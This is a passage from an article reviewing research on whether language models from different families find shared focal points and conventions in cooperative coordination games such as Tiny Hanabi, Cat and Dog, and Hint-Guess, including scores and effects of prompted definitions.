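|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the prompt | Cat | Square | A |
| Alphabetical order | Dog | Circle | A |
| Reading the signals as numbers | Dog | (no obvious numbers) | A |

In Tiny Hanabi, players don't need to agree on a rule, because all the likely rules lead to the same pairing. This avoids the regress of choosing a rule for choosing rules. The pairing of A with 1 also appears in many lists and codes, so a model may be partly recalling it, even if it has never seen this game.

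Agreement on the convention didn't guarantee good play. When Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 played the same game move by move with their own copies, they averaged 7.80 and 7.88, slightly less than the safe fallback, and earned nothing in about a fifth of their games. Programs written by different models therefore did better than these copies of one model. Writing a program for both roles may have forced the models to settle on a convention before they saw a card.

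GPT-5.2 also wrote a program that was cautious only as the first player, when it always chose B. As the second player, it treated a signal of A as card 1 and C as card 2. Two copies of this program would earn only 8 points, but it can earn 10 with a partner that uses the common convention, without relying on that partner to understand a signal.

Programs from different models also coordinated well in the Matrix Game, where each player picks one of eleven numbered options. With small exceptions, the pair earns 1 point for matching and almost nothing otherwise. Programs averaged 0.93 points when paired with other models' programs, and the scores imply that 29 of the 30 programs made compatible choices. Claude picked option 0 because starting at the beginning seemed the most universal habit. One DeepSeek program reasoned that most of the matching options lie on a diagonal of the payoff table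 and picked option 6, the middle of that diagonal.

Hayler and colleagues left this game out of their main results because success in it depends on players sharing an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. That makes sense for their purpose, but this game is the closest of theirs to the pure coordination games Schelling studied, and the programs solved it across all five families. Move-by-move play was again less reliable. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 0.62 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.78.

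### When the payoffs point somewhere else

The original Tiny Hanabi should be easier than the symmetrised version, because it has only one best solution. If the first player chooses C with card 2 and the second holds card 1, the pair earns nothing whatever the second player does. So the first player must use A for card 2 and C for card 1, and both players can work this out from the payoff table.

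But the programs averaged only 6.48 with other models' programs, below the safe 8 and well below the 9.53 they had earned when two solutions were equally good. The assignment of letters to cards with the best payoff went against alphabetical order, and the models disagreed about which to follow. GPT-5.2 derived the best solution. Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it called natural and memorable, and accepted an average of 9 points if both players followed it. If GPT-5.2's player goes first with card 2, it chooses A, which Claude's player reads as card 1.

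The Semantic Selection game is a simpler version of this conflict, in which one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best solution in every game of this kind, while the others alternated between the two approaches.

Both answers are defensible. If the lever with the arrow is worth 1 point, a player who thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the partner will choose it should choose it too. The other lever's extra hundredth of a point hardly matters as a reward, but it makes that lever unique, just as the arrow makes the first one unique. The game therefore has two focal points, and a player can't work out from the payoffs alone which one the partner will notice.

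The same competition occurs in a version that requires a mapping. Alice has to tell Bob which of four columns is active by choosing a row. Pairing A with 1, B with 2 and so on scores 1 point, but a scrambled pairing scores 1.01. Claude chose the alphabetical pairing in three of six runs, so even a single model was inconsistent here, although it had always followed the arrow.

An ordering therefore seems to carry over when the likely ways of applying it agree and the payoffs don't favor a different answer. This explanation fits these games well, but Hayler and colleagues didn't vary one feature at a time. For example, Cat and Dog also has more distracting meanings than Tiny Hanabi, such as a light as a warning.

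### Resemblance as common ground

Some solutions that carry over do not depend on an ordering. In Hint-Guess, each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter, such as 1B or 3C. One of the guesser's cards is the target, and only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows a card from their own hand, and both win if the guesser then picks the target.

The easiest hint is a card identical to the target. If the hinter doesn't have one, they can show a card with the same number or letter. Sometimes the guesser has to think about what the hinter did not show. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, while the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the target is 2B, the hinter can show 3C. It resembles neither of the guesser's cards, but the guesser can infer that the target is 2B, because a hinter who meant 1A would have shown 1A.

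Hayler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast in mixed pairs, playing move by move. Each model gave hints in twelve games of each type. The pairs won every game that required an exact match, a similarity or the kind of exclusion just described, and 92 percent of those that combined similarity with exclusion. These answers are derived, because the right hint depends on both hands. The models evidently grouped cards in similar ways and interpreted hints that avoided the obvious choice similarly.

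They did much worse when they wrote programs for the same game. GPT-5.4 sorted both hands, removed duplicates and matched cards by position, wrapping round to the start when one hand was longer. This code works if the partner uses it too. GPT-5.4 described it as simple and likely to be rediscovered, but other models were unlikely to arrive at it.

The same habit occasionally spoiled move-by-move play. In one game, Claude showed 1C because the target was 1C. Grok sorted both hands, saw that 1C was the second card in Claude's, and picked the second card in its own, which was 2A. Grok's code could in principle carry more information than resemblance, but Grok lost because Claude had used the simplest hint available.

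### Seventy-five short prompts

All these games require players to work out an answer. A less formal test posted on the forum LessWrong, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, mainly measures how far models from different families recall the same answers. It gave 75 short prompts, such as "an island" or "a surprising word", to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were told that they would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

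GPT-5 had the highest average, at 1.84 matches out of a possible 4, and the others averaged from 1.64 to 1.71. Across all the scores, two different models agreed about 43 percent of the time. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and four chose Springfield when asked for a minor town in the United States. Four also answered "an unusual phrase" with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous.

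Some failures came from answers that didn't take other models into account. Grok answered "an AI model" with "Grok". For "a random looking string", it gave a 36-character identifier that is the example in a well-known technical standard for such codes. The post treats this answer as a joke, but it was a better choice than it looks. Grok seems to have given the most famous random-looking string it could recall, but no shorter string was famous enough to lead the other models to the same answer.

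All five models answered "pond" to the prompt "a minor lake". The author found this especially impressive because the usual strategy would be to name a famous example, and minor lakes are not famous. But the models may have treated the prompt as a crossword clue. One commenter suspected they hadn't always understood the task, and pointed to the prompt "a rich man", which produced answers such as "A poor man" and "If I were a Rich Man".

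Another commenter objected that the test shows shared bias, not coordination. The commenter argued that the models repeat common patterns from similar training text without thinking about each other, and that the test has no condition that could distinguish this from coordination. The author replied by quoting Claude's reasoning about "an island". Claude described the task as a coordination game and said it was looking for a "Schelling point answer", a term the prompt doesn't use.

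The quotation shows that Claude understood the aim, but not that the aim changed its answer. Testing that requires a baseline of what the models say when they have no reason to match, which the author agreed would be interesting. Ballestero and colleagues included one and found that different models agreed about 70 percent as often when any answer would do as when they were trying to match. If the five models on LessWrong behaved similarly, most of their agreement came from shared habits and a smaller part from thinking about the others.

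### Agreeing on a principle in advance

Developers who can't agree on every convention might still agree on a general method. This works fairly well in reinforcement learning. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents with other-play, which relabels a game according to its symmetries. They wrote 22 versions of the training program with different networks and settings, and kept the 11 whose agents played competently with themselves. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

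The language-model results look quite different here. Programs that GPT-5.2 wrote separately worked well together, as did Gemini's, but both models' programs failed with everyone else's. The comparison favors other-play, however, because one team wrote all the versions and varied only technical details, so they probably differed less than separate companies' products would. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game.

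Language models can share a written principle instead of a training method. Aharon and colleagues put a ranking of properties in their prompts to guide models on which options to prefer, but it barely helped. Hayler and colleagues instead gave models a text on which reasons to distrust, which they called a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-crafted version, a model should avoid a plan if it uses a signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, or if it assigns roles that the players could swap.

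For Cat and Dog, this worked almost perfectly. The researchers paired four models in every combination and had them play move by move, five games per pairing. They compared the definition with few-shot examples, which described three other games and demonstrated good play in each. The table covers the 60 games between different models. The failure counts were calculated from the reported scores and standard errors.

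| Prompt | Average score | Games that lost 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | 2.92 | 10 |
| Rules and few-shot examples | 4.83 | 3 |
| Rules and hand-crafted definition | 5.00 | 0 |

With the definition, Alice removed the wall in every game. The examples probably helped too, although Hayler and colleagues are right that five games per pairing are too few to be sure. The average result with the examples was close to that with the definition, but only because some lucky signals made up for the failures. When models played with their own copies, the average fell from 4.5 to 2.75 with the examples, which is probably noise.

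The definition also reversed the effect of reasoning effort on GPT-5 mini, whose scores had fallen as effort rose. With the definition, it scored 4.47 at low effort and 4.92 at high effort, so more thinking no longer led it to assume a convention. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 5 at every effort level. This suggests that the models had lacked a reason to question their first idea, and that the extra reasoning had not been harmful in itself.

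Cat and Dog is an easy test for this text, though, because the question about replaceable conventions describes the game's main difficulty almost exactly. Programs for other games are a better test. The next table gives average scores between different models' programs.

| Game | Safe fallback | Without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round version | 50 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
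| Tiny Hanabi, original | 8 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrised | 8 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Matrix Game | none | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Permuted Levers | none | 5.49 | 5.92 |

Only the gain in Cat and Dog is large compared with the uncertainty. Although the definition doesn't mention payoffs, it also led models to choose the higher-paying lever consistently in the Semantic Selection game. Perhaps the models treated following an arrow as a convention.

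In the symmetrised Tiny Hanabi, the definition made results worse. It forbids conventions like pairing A with 1, since the reverse would work equally well if everyone used it. A model that follows the definition should therefore give up a convention that all the families already shared. If all the programs had switched to the fallback, they would have earned 8, but because only some did, they averaged 7.10. The share of games that earned nothing rose from 3 to 16 percent.

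Gemini's and DeepSeek's programs illustrate what went wrong. With the definition, they always earned exactly 8 when playing themselves, so both must have stopped signalling. With other models' programs, Gemini's still averaged 8.42, while DeepSeek's averaged 6.10. Apparently, Gemini's programs could still read a partner's signal, but DeepSeek's often could not. The definition rules out relying on a convention but doesn't distinguish sending a signal from reading one.

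The losses in the Matrix Game have a simpler cause, since a rule against conventions gives no guidance when every choice depends on one. Judging by the scores, four of DeepSeek's six programs abandoned the option that the other models kept choosing. Oddly, when Grok 4.1 Fast played this game move by move with a copy of itself, the same definition raised its average from 0.62 to 0.97.

Caution also lowered scores in the ten-round version of Cat and Dog. Playing move by move with their own copies, Grok and GPT-5.2 had both averaged more than 80 points by learning from earlier rounds. When given the definition, both revealed the lever every time and earned 50. Hayler and colleagues consider this better than relying on brittle conventions, which seems reasonable when a failure would be catastrophic. In this game, though, the players gave up more than 30 points to avoid a risk that feedback had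 already made small.

"Reasoning and Recall in Finding Focal Points for Unprecedented Coordination Problems" describes an automatic search for a better definition. The search began with five one-sentence definitions, and GPT-5.4 proposed changes over twenty steps. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs to play two games, Cat and Dog and a game about crossing a fragile bridge. A language-model critic revised the programs to comply with each definition, and the search measured how well the revised programs played together. It kept a definition unless another did at least as well in both games and better in one.

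The new definition was about two thirds shorter than the hand-crafted one. Under it, models should prefer actions that make sense under any of several plausible interpretations the partner might have, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one particular unstated reason. This wording seems more sensible for Tiny Hanabi because it refers to plausible interpretations rather than every equivalent convention. When Grok played move by move with a copy of itself, the new definition worked better overall than the hand-crafted one. It also brought modest gains between programs written by different models, although the search had used only Grok's programs. In the other model families, it didn't improve agreement between separate programs written by the same model.

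Neither definition raised scores in a reduced version of Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 that two of its cards were 1s. One was useful, but the other duplicated a card already on the table. GPT-5.2 remembered a convention popular with human players, that a partner only points out cards worth playing, so it played the older of the two. But Gemini wasn't following that convention. The older card was the duplicate, and playing it ended the game with a score of zero.
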